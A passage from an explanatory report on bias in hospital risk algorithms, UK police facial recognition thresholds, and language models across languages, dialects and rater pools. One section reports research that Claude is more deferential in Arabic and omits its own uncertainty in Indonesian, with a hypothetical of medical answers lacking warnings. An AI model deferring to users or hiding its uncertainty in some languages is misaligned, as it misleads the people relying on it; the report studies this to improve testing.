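No database records health needs directly, so auditors have to use several imperfect measures, such as diagnoses, blood test results and blood pressure. These exist only for people who see a doctor, so they may understate illness in a group with poor access to care. The model trained on chronic conditions may therefore still have selected too few Black patients. For emergency triage, the playbook's team asked doctors and nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, then looked for them in the records. The existing system caught those conditions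 more often in white patients than in Black patients.

If the audit finds a problem, the playbook advises retraining on a measure closer to the ideal target and repeating the comparison. If that is impossible, the organisation should collect new data or stop using the algorithm.

Standard checks cannot replace this procedure. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional test of validity would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) asks the necessary question, whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. According to the playbook, wrong targets are far more common than models that have the right target but predict it poorly for some groups. That claim is based on its authors' work with dozens of organisations,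 but the playbook gives no count.

### Whether health systems have changed their targets

Recent surveys show more checking for bias but do not report what hospitals' models predict. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Among those hospitals, the share using it to identify high-risk outpatients, as the algorithm in the *Science* study did, rose from 78% to 87% in a year.

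The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%. However, 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital evaluated models for bias, and only about half of the hospitals contacted for the survey responded. A hospital could also count itself in the 57% if it had confirmed that a model predicts cost equally well for Black and white patients.

The models most like the one in the Science study may get less scrutiny than others. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes an analysis of an earlier survey, which found that hospitals using models for inpatient risk were more likely to test them on their own patients than hospitals using them for outpatient follow-up. The University of Minnesota, where the analysis's lead author, Paige Nong, works, adds that hospitals with less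 money and expertise were less likely to evaluate their models. These hospitals would also find it hardest to retrain a model on a new target, so they would depend on the developer to do it.

Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are developing ways to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. The article provides a pre-purchase checklist and model contract clauses. A health system could use such clauses to require the developer to disclose what the algorithm predicts and to test those predictions against a measure of illness for each group.

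## British police face search: one threshold, unequal errors

Unlike the hospital algorithm, the software that British police use to search for suspects has the right target, which is whether two photographs show the same person. But it still makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The number and kind of mistakes depend on the threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a possible match. In 2024 police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce this inequality, then reversed the change the following month because searches were producing fewer leads.

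### How a search works

The Police National Database contains about 19 million custody images, photographs of people whom police have detained at a station. A search starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that often comes from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. The software compares the probe image with the custody images, gives each comparison a similarity score, and lists the best matches above the threshold.

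A trained operator looks through these candidates. If the operator thinks one of them is the person in the picture, an investigating officer checks the match again and should look for other evidence before acting. Under police rules, a match is intelligence, not evidence. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, sometimes to identify a missing or dead person rather than a suspect.

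Two rates describe how accurate the searches are:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person, among searches for people who are in the database.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return anybody at all, among searches for people who are not in the database.

Investigators can't calculate either rate from everyday searches because they don't know whether the person they are looking for is in the database. Calculating the rates requires a test in which the testers already know the correct answers.

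The two kinds of error also affect different people. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved or a missing person unidentified. A false positive may make someone a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with, because their old custody photograph resembles the probe image.

### 401 volunteers and 180,000 custody images

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reports the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It examined the version of the Cognitec software then in use, with photographs of 401 people who had agreed to take part, most from agencies for actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets. The photographs included custody-style portraits, outdoor phone pictures and selfies.

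The laboratory added portraits of these volunteers to about 180,000 real custody images from the Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 images for each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women, and Asian, Black and white men). It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own portrait in the database and 3,914 without it.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches (99.9%), with almost no difference between groups. But without a threshold, every search for someone not in the database also returns a list of wrong people. The next table shows both rates, in per cent, at the five thresholds the laboratory tried.

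| Threshold | Found: Asian | Found: Black | Found: white | False positives: Asian | False positives: Black | False positives: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9 | 86.9 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.70 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 11.6 |

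At a threshold of 0.8, the 5.5% false positive rate for Black subjects combines 9.9% for Black women with 0.4% for Black men. As in the audits of commercial face analysis, results by ethnicity alone would have understated the error rate for Black women. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

Campaigners and journalists often quote these results as ratios, such as 100 times as many false positives for Asian faces as for white ones. The exact ratio is much less certain than the existence of a gap. White volunteers accounted for roughly 1,600 of the searches without a true match, so their 0.04% rate represents about one false positive, and a second would have halved the ratio. The 9.9% rate for Black women comes from 60 people and could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the 0.1% rate for white women.

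### What moving the threshold does

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false positive in the test. But the software then missed 13% of the Black subjects who were in the database (17% of the Black men), 9% of the white subjects and 2% of the Asian subjects. Asian subjects had far more false positives than white subjects at 0.8, but the lowest miss rate of any ethnic group at 0.9.

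A different threshold for each group would not solve the problem. At 0.8, the software found 98.7% of the white subjects with almost no false positives. To get as few false positives for Black subjects, police would need a threshold between 0.85 and 0.9, where the software found between 96.8% and 86.9% of them. The software is worse at telling Black people apart, and the threshold determines whether this leads to more false suspects or more missed matches. Police would also have to guess the ethnicity of an unknown person before every search.

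The inequality in false positives is more serious for the people concerned than the inequality in misses. An innocent person on the candidate list may get a visit from the police. A guilty person whom the software misses has little reason to complain, although the victim does. This is a good reason to give false positives more weight, at least in searches for suspects.

A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these photographs. The software found at least 96.8% of each ethnic group, and the laboratory judged the remaining differences in false positives not statistically significant. However, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women. Under the laboratory's criteria, a system can count as equitable if the differences between groups are not significant, which is easier to achieve in a small test than in a large one.

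Most of the volunteers' photographs in the test were sharp and showed the whole face, unlike many of the images used in real searches. The National Physical Laboratory notes that similarity scores change with image quality, so a threshold that works for selfies may reject many correct matches from a blurred CCTV picture.

The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the one in the test, and its mix of people is different. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. If the database has the same make-up as the arrest figures the laboratory cites, it contains about 190,000 images of Black women and 13 million of white men, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. A search for a Black woman would then have about six times as many chances of a false match as in the test, and a search for a white man more than 400 times as many. At the same threshold,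 false positives should be more common for everyone than in the test, but the ratio between groups may well be smaller.

### Counting leads instead of correct matches

The police had known about the differences for some time, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false positives among women than men. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a National Physical Laboratory review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under.

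The council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to its own documents. The share of searches that produced a potential match also fell, from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had "returned results of limited benefit", and the council went back to the lower threshold.

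The forces were judging the software by how many searches returned a candidate, a success metric that counts a search as successful even if every candidate is the wrong person. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and 200 of the people they are looking for are in the database. The table shows what would happen at two thresholds, given the overall rates from the laboratory's test.

| | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.85 |
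|---|---|---|
| Right people found | 200 | 195 |
| Searches that return only wrong people | 261 | 2 |
| Searches with a potential match | 46% | 20% |

By the forces' measure, the software has become less than half as useful, although it has lost only five of the 200 correct matches. The real loss was probably greater, because CCTV pictures are worse than the volunteers' photographs. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how much of what the police lost was useful. To find out, they would have to record how many candidates turned out to be the right person.

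POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras in 2024–25 were correct. Officers can check a live alert by speaking to the person in front of them, but it may take weeks to find out whether a retrospective match was right.

The police case for the lower threshold is that officers review every candidate, so a long list that includes the right person is more useful to an investigation than an empty one. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that nobody takes further action until trained officers have carefully reviewed the results. In a murder inquiry with no other leads, a detective might reasonably want to see even weak matches.

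Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches harm the people involved and waste police time. Essex Police was more cautious with live facial recognition. It paused deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

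The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The government's *Summary* gives a true positive rate of over 99% at the operational setting. In the laboratory's test, the rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4% at 0.85, so police probably use a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between ethnic groups are large. The *Summary* describes these differences as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

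### What inspectors found about human review

The laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't show how well officers reject wrong candidates. In response to the test, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use retrospective searches. The inspectorate published its report in November 2026.

Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to report passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Others did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users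 had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

These findings weaken the main argument for the lower threshold, because officers can compensate for extra false positives only if they treat each candidate as unproven. However, the inspectors describe the worst cases as few, and the extracts do not include the share of wrong candidates that officers reject. That share might also differ by ethnicity, just as AI help widened the gap in generalist doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin.

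According to inspection figures in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face recognition, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match. Forces may have counted these searches differently from those behind the earlier figures, but 74% would be hard to explain if police had gone back to the threshold that produced 14%.

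Nobody knows how many people have suffered from a wrong match. According to the police chiefs' documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database as of November 2025. But police do not always log their use of the technology, according to CaraComp's summary of the inspection, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred. In *Facial Recognition Technology*, a March 2026 letter to the Home Secretary, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights cited allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after misidentifications. It asked how the Home Office tracks such arrests and how many there have been.

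### A replacement with a perfect score

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers and custody images. Idemia uses a different scale for its scores. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches with a true match and returned nobody in the searches without one, so there was no difference between groups.

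Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a threshold of 2010, 5% of searches for people not in the database returned a match. This false positive rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those aged 42 or over. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

This is a large improvement on Cognitec's software, which had no threshold at which it found everybody without false positives. It also shows that the police do not always have to choose between accuracy and equality, because a better algorithm can distinguish the right person from others more clearly in every group.

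Even a perfect score doesn't rule out errors. The test included only 60 Black women, so by the rule of three a problem could still affect up to about 5% of the group. Several photographs of the same woman add less information than photographs of different women. The laboratory also used one category for all Black volunteers and one age band from 42 to 76, which could hide differences within those groups. CaraComp cites research on a leading system that wrongly matched West African women over 65 about 358 times for every wrong match of an Eastern European man between 35 and 50.

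The bigger doubt is whether blurred CCTV images lower the scores of correct matches. If they do, police forces will again see fewer leads and have a reason to ask for a threshold below 3052. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police must use only the settings without significant bias. That question matters more than the perfect score because the earlier dispute was about whether forces would accept a safer setting.

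Police have not yet adopted the new algorithm nationally. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to start operational testing early in 2026. In November 2026 its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that forces would be able to introduce the algorithm "from next year". Searches of the national database in December 2026 presumably still use the Cognitec software, apart from any pilots. The Home Office also calls the new algorithm "without bias" in the announcement, a stronger claim than the laboratory's finding of no differences within a certain range of thresholds on one set of photographs.

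### The law proposed in November 2026

No single law governs police use of face recognition in Britain, and the inspectorate found that this makes it harder for forces to understand their powers and the safeguards they need. On 4 November 2026 the government proposed a new legal framework for England and Wales that would require independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would monitor compliance and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies.

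A requirement to test would not have prevented the reversal in 2024, because the police had commissioned research and knew the results when they chose the less equal setting. A stronger rule would let police use the software only if its false positive rate did not exceed a set limit for any group, measured at the threshold and on the kinds of picture they actually use. The Home Office's announcement gives no such limit and does not make clear whether forces would have to publish their thresholds.

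William Webster, the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but listed several gaps. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The details should follow in a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

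### Who gets searched and scanned

Even an algorithm with equal error rates can affect groups unequally if police search for some groups more than others. The National Physical Laboratory demonstrated this with the Cognitec results at a threshold of 0.7. If the probe images showed equal numbers of people from each group, Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. If the probe images had the same mix as police arrests, the shares would be 9% and 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of probe images can affect equality more than the algorithm's bias does.

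The second set of figures shows both effects. Black women make up about 1% of the arrests, so their 9% of the wrong candidates is still far more than their share of the searches.

Police also choose whom to scan with officer-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches for a match on the spot. South Wales Police scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way in 2025. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned but only about 7% of the area's population, according to force figures in Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Relative to population, they were scanned at about four times the rate of white people.

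Population share is an imperfect comparison, because officers do not scan residents at random. More than half of the scans were of people whom officers suspected of committing a crime, being unlawfully at large or breaching bail. But people from ethnic minorities made up only 11% of arrests in the area. If the scans had matched that figure, about 30 of the 271 people would have been from ethnic minorities instead of about 65, a difference too large to put down to chance. Arrests are not a neutral standard either, since they partly reflect whom the police choose to stop. The force acknowledged "concerns about disproportionality" and is reviewing its approach.

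If the software wrongly matched 1% of the people scanned in every group, a resident from an ethnic minority would still be about four times as likely as a white resident to be falsely matched, because officers scan ethnic minority residents more often. Even if the software made no mistakes, those residents would still be about four times as likely to have an officer photograph their face and search for it in a police database.

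Black people are probably also over-represented in the custody image database, since they make up about 4% of the population of England and Wales but nearly 10% of arrests in the figures that the laboratory used. Anyone in the database can appear as a candidate in someone else's case. The inspectorate found that forces had kept images they should have deleted. Deleting them would protect the people pictured from false matches at any threshold.

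The proposed law would require police use of face recognition to be intelligence-led and proportionate. The Home Office says this means using it only when officers believe wanted people could be in an area. That rule suits a camera van better than an officer deciding whether to photograph one person. A watchdog would need a record of whom officers scanned, why, and what happened next to check those decisions. The South Wales figures became public only because the campaign group Big Brother Watch requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

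## Language models: languages, dialects and whose judgements count

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get questions in many languages. People disagree about the best answer to some of these questions, whereas a police face search has a right answer even when nobody knows it. The models' training text may contain little of a group's language or dialect, and their tests may be exams translated from English. The people whose ratings are used in training may also have different values from the group's.

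### How much text each language has

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the web, where English dominates. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) uses a web collection that covers more than 400 languages. Hindi is one of the world's most widely spoken languages, but in that collection Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as much text as English. Only 8% of the training text for Llama 3, an open model from Meta, was in languages other than English.

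Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The software that splits the text, called a tokeniser, has a limited vocabulary, which developers usually fill with the most frequent sequences in their data. Common English words therefore tend to get one token each, while a word in a language that is scarce in the data may be split into many.

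Suppose an English request takes 100 tokens and its Burmese translation takes 300. A company that charges by the token will charge three times as much for the Burmese version. Because the model can take in only a fixed number of tokens at once, it can handle a Burmese document only a third as long as an English one. It also has to learn what Burmese words mean from smaller, less informative pieces.

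### Learning one language from another

Text in one language can improve a model's command of another, just as older patients' skin images improved accuracy on younger patients. Longpre and colleagues measured this effect by training models on equal parts of two languages and checking how much text each model needed to match one trained only on the target language. If the second language contributes nothing, the mixed model needs twice as much text, because only half of it is in the target language. The second language helps if the model needs less than that and interferes if it needs more. Of 1,444 language pairs, the researchers measured 80 directly and estimated the rest.

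English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other language. Sharing a writing system helped more than sharing a language family, probably because languages with the same script have many tokens in common. Help is not always mutual, and Urdu and Pashto interfered with all the other languages in the comparison.

Longpre and colleagues summarise transfer as an effective amount of data:

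effective data = own text + τ₁ × text in language 1 + τ₂ × text in language 2 + … + τ₀ × all other text

Each τ is the value of a token in another language relative to a token in the target language. Suppose two languages each have 1 billion tokens of their own. The first has a close relative with 100 billion tokens in the same script, and τ is 0.1, so its effective data are 1 + 10 = 11 billion tokens. The second has its own script and no close relative. If τ is 0.01 for the same 100 billion tokens, its effective data are 1 + 1 = 2 billion tokens. The second language would need ten times as much text of its own to match the first.

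Developers can also train a model on the same text repeatedly, but each repetition helps less than the last. Longpre and colleagues found this for Hindi and Swahili.

A model of a given size has limited capacity, so adding languages can make it worse at each one. Longpre and colleagues estimate that going from 10 languages to 40 without losing quality requires a model about 1.4 times as large, 2.74 times as much text in total and about 3.8 times as much computing. This is about 32% less text per language, because training on some languages also improves the model in others. The estimate assumes equal amounts of text in every language, which is far from the real situation, and the largest models in the study had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

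### Why translating an English exam is not enough

Many developers measure multilingual ability with translations of MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including US history and US law. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. At least three annotators judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

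Global MMLU found that 28% of the questions it sampled from the MMLU benchmark required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions that needed geographic knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Of those tied to one culture, 86.5% were about Western culture and 1.1% about African cultures. Even in a perfect Yoruba translation, a question about the United States tests knowledge of the United States rather than Nigeria.

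The choice of questions also affected how the models ranked. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then again on each part of it. On the questions that needed no cultural knowledge, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, by a total of 3.7 places, compared with 5.7 models and 7.3 places on the culturally sensitive questions.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of culture. Questions without cultural content make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them was likely to resemble the overall ranking anyway. The two parts also cover different subjects, so a model may move up because it is better at history than at chemistry. A buyer should still ask for separate scores, as Singh and colleagues recommend, because a single score mixes two abilities.

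Translation also adds errors. Human reviewers edited 36.9% of a sample of the machine-translated questions. A model that gets a garbled question wrong may be able to answer a clear version correctly.

Some newer benchmarks start from questions that people write in their own language about their own region. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists several from 2025, including INCLUDE, MultiLoKo and Global-PIQA. But none of the global benchmarks of this kind that the paper reviews covers Sundanese, Ilocano or Cebuano, which together have about 60 million speakers. The paper's own benchmark covers all three. It consists of professional translations of existing tests, so it measures language skill better than local knowledge.

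### The gap in late 2026

For the best models, the gap with English on exam questions has nearly closed. The following table gives scores in four languages as a percentage of the same model's English score. The scores come from the current version of *Multilingual support*, a guide by Claude's maker, Anthropic, and from figures the company gave in 2025.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
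|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 96.9 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 98.0 | 96.7 | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (2024) | 94.6 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The 2026 scores come from Global-MMLU, and the older ones come from a professional translation released by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The comparison is still fair for Swahili and Yoruba, because Singh and colleagues took the Global-MMLU questions in those languages from OpenAI's translation.

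The gap looks larger when measured by error rates. In 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 90.1% of the questions correctly in English and 58.5% in Yoruba, so it made about four times as many errors in Yoruba. If Fable 5.2 answers 95% correctly in English, its Yoruba score, which is 98.5% of its English score, means an error rate of 6.4% in Yoruba and 5% in English. Some of this modest difference could be due to the questions Anthropic left out, which made up as much as 1.7% of the total.

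The gap between English and other languages is larger for the Haiku models, which are small and cheap. If Haiku 5.5 is right 90% of the time in English, it makes more than twice as many errors in Yoruba. A company with customers in a poor country may well choose the cheaper model, so speakers of languages with little training data may get the version that works worst for them.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports averages of 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU and 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. Either average could hide low scores in a few languages, but the MILU result is encouraging because MILU includes local knowledge that MMLU lacks.

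Han and colleagues found a similar divide between large and small models in Southeast Asian languages. Their table compares English with eight languages they class as low-resource, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Javanese. The mathematics score is the percentage of school problems the model solved. The reading score measures how closely the words of the model's answer match those of the expected answer.

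| Model | Mathematics: English | Mathematics: eight languages | Reading: English | Reading: eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 96.0 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 36.2 | 71.9 | 37.9 |

Qwen2.5 7B solved nearly as many mathematics problems in English as models that did far better in the other languages, so a small model's English score is a poor guide to its performance in other languages. The models also tended to reason better in English than in the language of the question.

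Tasks that require writing in a language expose larger gaps than exam questions do. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate texts through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 with high-resource languages and 79.4 with low-resource ones, where the next-best model scored 64.4.

The gap is also wider for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated tasks involving email, calendars and other apps into ten languages and tested seven agents on them. Each agent had three attempts at each task. The share of tasks completed was 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English.

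Some of that difference comes from the test. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to translation faults and 10% to errors in the automatic grading. If the same split applied to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the smallest gap, the agent itself would account for about 4.8 of the 8.8 points. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian often do not mark whether a noun is singular or plural, and without that cue the agents sometimes did more than the user had asked. Several stronger models have appeared since and may have smaller gaps.

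### Whether scale will close the gap

An optimist could argue that larger models and transfer between languages will close these gaps without targeted work. The trend in the Claude scores supports this, and it began before those models. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes tests in five African languages. On one set of questions, accuracy in Hausa rose from 26.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 58.5% with GPT-4o mini, and in Amharic from 6.1% to 42.7%.

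The results from Southeast Asia also support the optimist's view. SEA-LION v4, a model adapted to the region, did little better than Gemma 3, a general model of the same size, and the leading general models beat both by a wide margin. A hospital in Laos choosing a model today would probably do better with a leading general model than with a small regional one.

However, these results don't separate the effect of scale from that of targeted work. Anthropic trains on a "proprietary mix" of data, so outsiders can't tell whether performance in Yoruba improved because the models grew or because Anthropic bought or generated more Yoruba text. Caciolai and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Qwen family and found that the gap between English and other languages did not shrink as the models grew. Letting the agents reason for longer also did little to narrow it.

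The case for optimism is strongest for languages with a fair amount of text and for questions with one right answer. It is weaker for isolated languages, which gain less from transfer, and for the thousands of languages that no benchmark covers. Even for Yoruba, no one could see that the gap had closed until somebody translated the MMLU questions.

### What an English safety test can miss

The language used can affect a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. In July 2026 Anthropic published research on the values that Claude expresses in different languages. According to the summary in *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), Claude tends to challenge the user's assumptions in English and Russian, is more deferential in Arabic, and carries out requests in Indonesian without mentioning its own uncertainty.

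A safety test that runs mainly in English can miss failures in other languages. A developer might confirm that a model warns English speakers when it is unsure of a medical answer, and never learn that Indonesian speakers get the same answer without the warning. Testing in more languages fixes this only if the grading also works in those languages. Many developers use a second model as the grader. Caciolai and colleagues found that the standard instructions for their grader contained only English examples, so it could reject correct work in another language. They rewrote the instructions and checked the grader against human judgements in every language.

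### Judgements about a speaker's dialect

Within a single language, a model can understand a dialect and still treat its speakers worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Hofmann and colleagues tested how language models judge speakers of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They gave the models short texts in this dialect or in standard American English and asked about the writer, without mentioning race. The models matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often.

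When Hofmann and colleagues mentioned race explicitly, the same models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the contrast was especially strong in the newer models of the time, such as GPT-4, which had undergone training with human feedback. A developer who tested only with explicit mentions of race would have concluded that this training had worked.

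Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested a range of newer open and closed models for the stereotypes they associate with each dialect, and found that the bias was stronger when a model received two texts together. An employer who asks a model to rank job applications is making this kind of comparison. The study measured associations, not real decisions, so it doesn't show how many applicants would lose out.

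Training data and success metrics probably both contribute to language models' problems with African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because developers' filters for low-quality text remove it disproportionately. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined reward models, which score a language model's responses during training by predicting what human raters would prefer. These were biased against text in the dialect and were about 4% less accurate on it on average. Adding more of the dialect to the training text would not correct a reward model that gives it lower scores, so developers have to test the training text and the reward model separately.

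### Who the raters are

To train a reward model, developers ask raters to choose the best of several responses to the same request. The reward model learns to predict these choices. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model, which makes the raters' preferences the success metric.

Leading companies publish little about these people. Anthropic's system card describes a commitment to fair pay and safe working conditions for its crowd workers, but its section on them does not give their number, countries or languages. Public datasets are more informative. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta compare their dataset, Community Alignment, with two older ones: HH, which Anthropic released in 2022, and PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield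 and colleagues, 2024).

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

Each HH rater contributed about 1,470 comparisons on average, so one person's taste could noticeably affect the result.

The PRISM raters were born in 75 countries, though they all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. They talked to 21 models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones, and rated the responses from 1 to 100. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among raters in the United States, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa.

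Some of these shifts are probably noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people varied considerably. But the raters' choice of topics doesn't fully explain their disagreements, because people's preferences differed even when they asked the same question. For example, fourteen people, half of them religious, asked in much the same words whether God exists.

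Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses to everyday requests, such as for help with writing or travel plans. The responses reflected different values, for instance by offering religious or secular comfort after a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a developer who made one version of a chatbot for India and another for France would still disappoint many people in both.

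The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the people surveyed had preferences within the range the models covered.

### What averaging does to a minority view

Suppose 80 raters belong to a majority and 20 to a minority, and they rate two responses out of 100.

| | Majority (80 raters) | Minority (20 raters) | Average |
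|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| Response B | 70 | 65 | 69 |

Response A has the higher average rating, although each minority rater scores it 35 points lower than B and each majority rater scores it only 10 points higher. If the minority makes up 20% of the users, the sample is already representative, so recruiting raters in proportion to the population would not change the outcome.

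Most training uses choices between responses instead of ratings, which disadvantages the minority even more because a choice doesn't record how strongly somebody feels. If the majority rated A at 71 and B at 70, A's average would drop to 62.8, below B's 69, but A would still win by 80 votes to 20.

A common type of reward model gives each response a score *r* and assumes that

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

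When 80% of raters prefer A to B, the reward model scores A higher by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which correctly reflects the raters' split. But the language model gets a higher score whenever it answers with A, so training pushes it towards giving A to everyone, including people who would have chosen B. If the same minority disagrees with the majority on ten questions, the language model can end up giving the majority's answer to all ten.

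Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect in their American data. They let different samples of raters choose a single model for everybody, then calculated how well it suited each group. Models chosen by samples of 100 white people appeared to suit the population better on average than those chosen by representative samples of 100, but they appeared to suit people who were not white less well. Raters who saw the most popular model, usually alongside three others, made it their first choice only 45% of the time.

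### Alternatives to a single average

A developer could train a separate reward model for each group and maximise the lowest group score, much as group DRO minimises the highest group loss during training. In the example this selects Response B, because its lowest group score is 65, compared with 30 for the alternative. But somebody has to decide which groups count, and, as with any worst-group target, one unusual group can determine the outcome.

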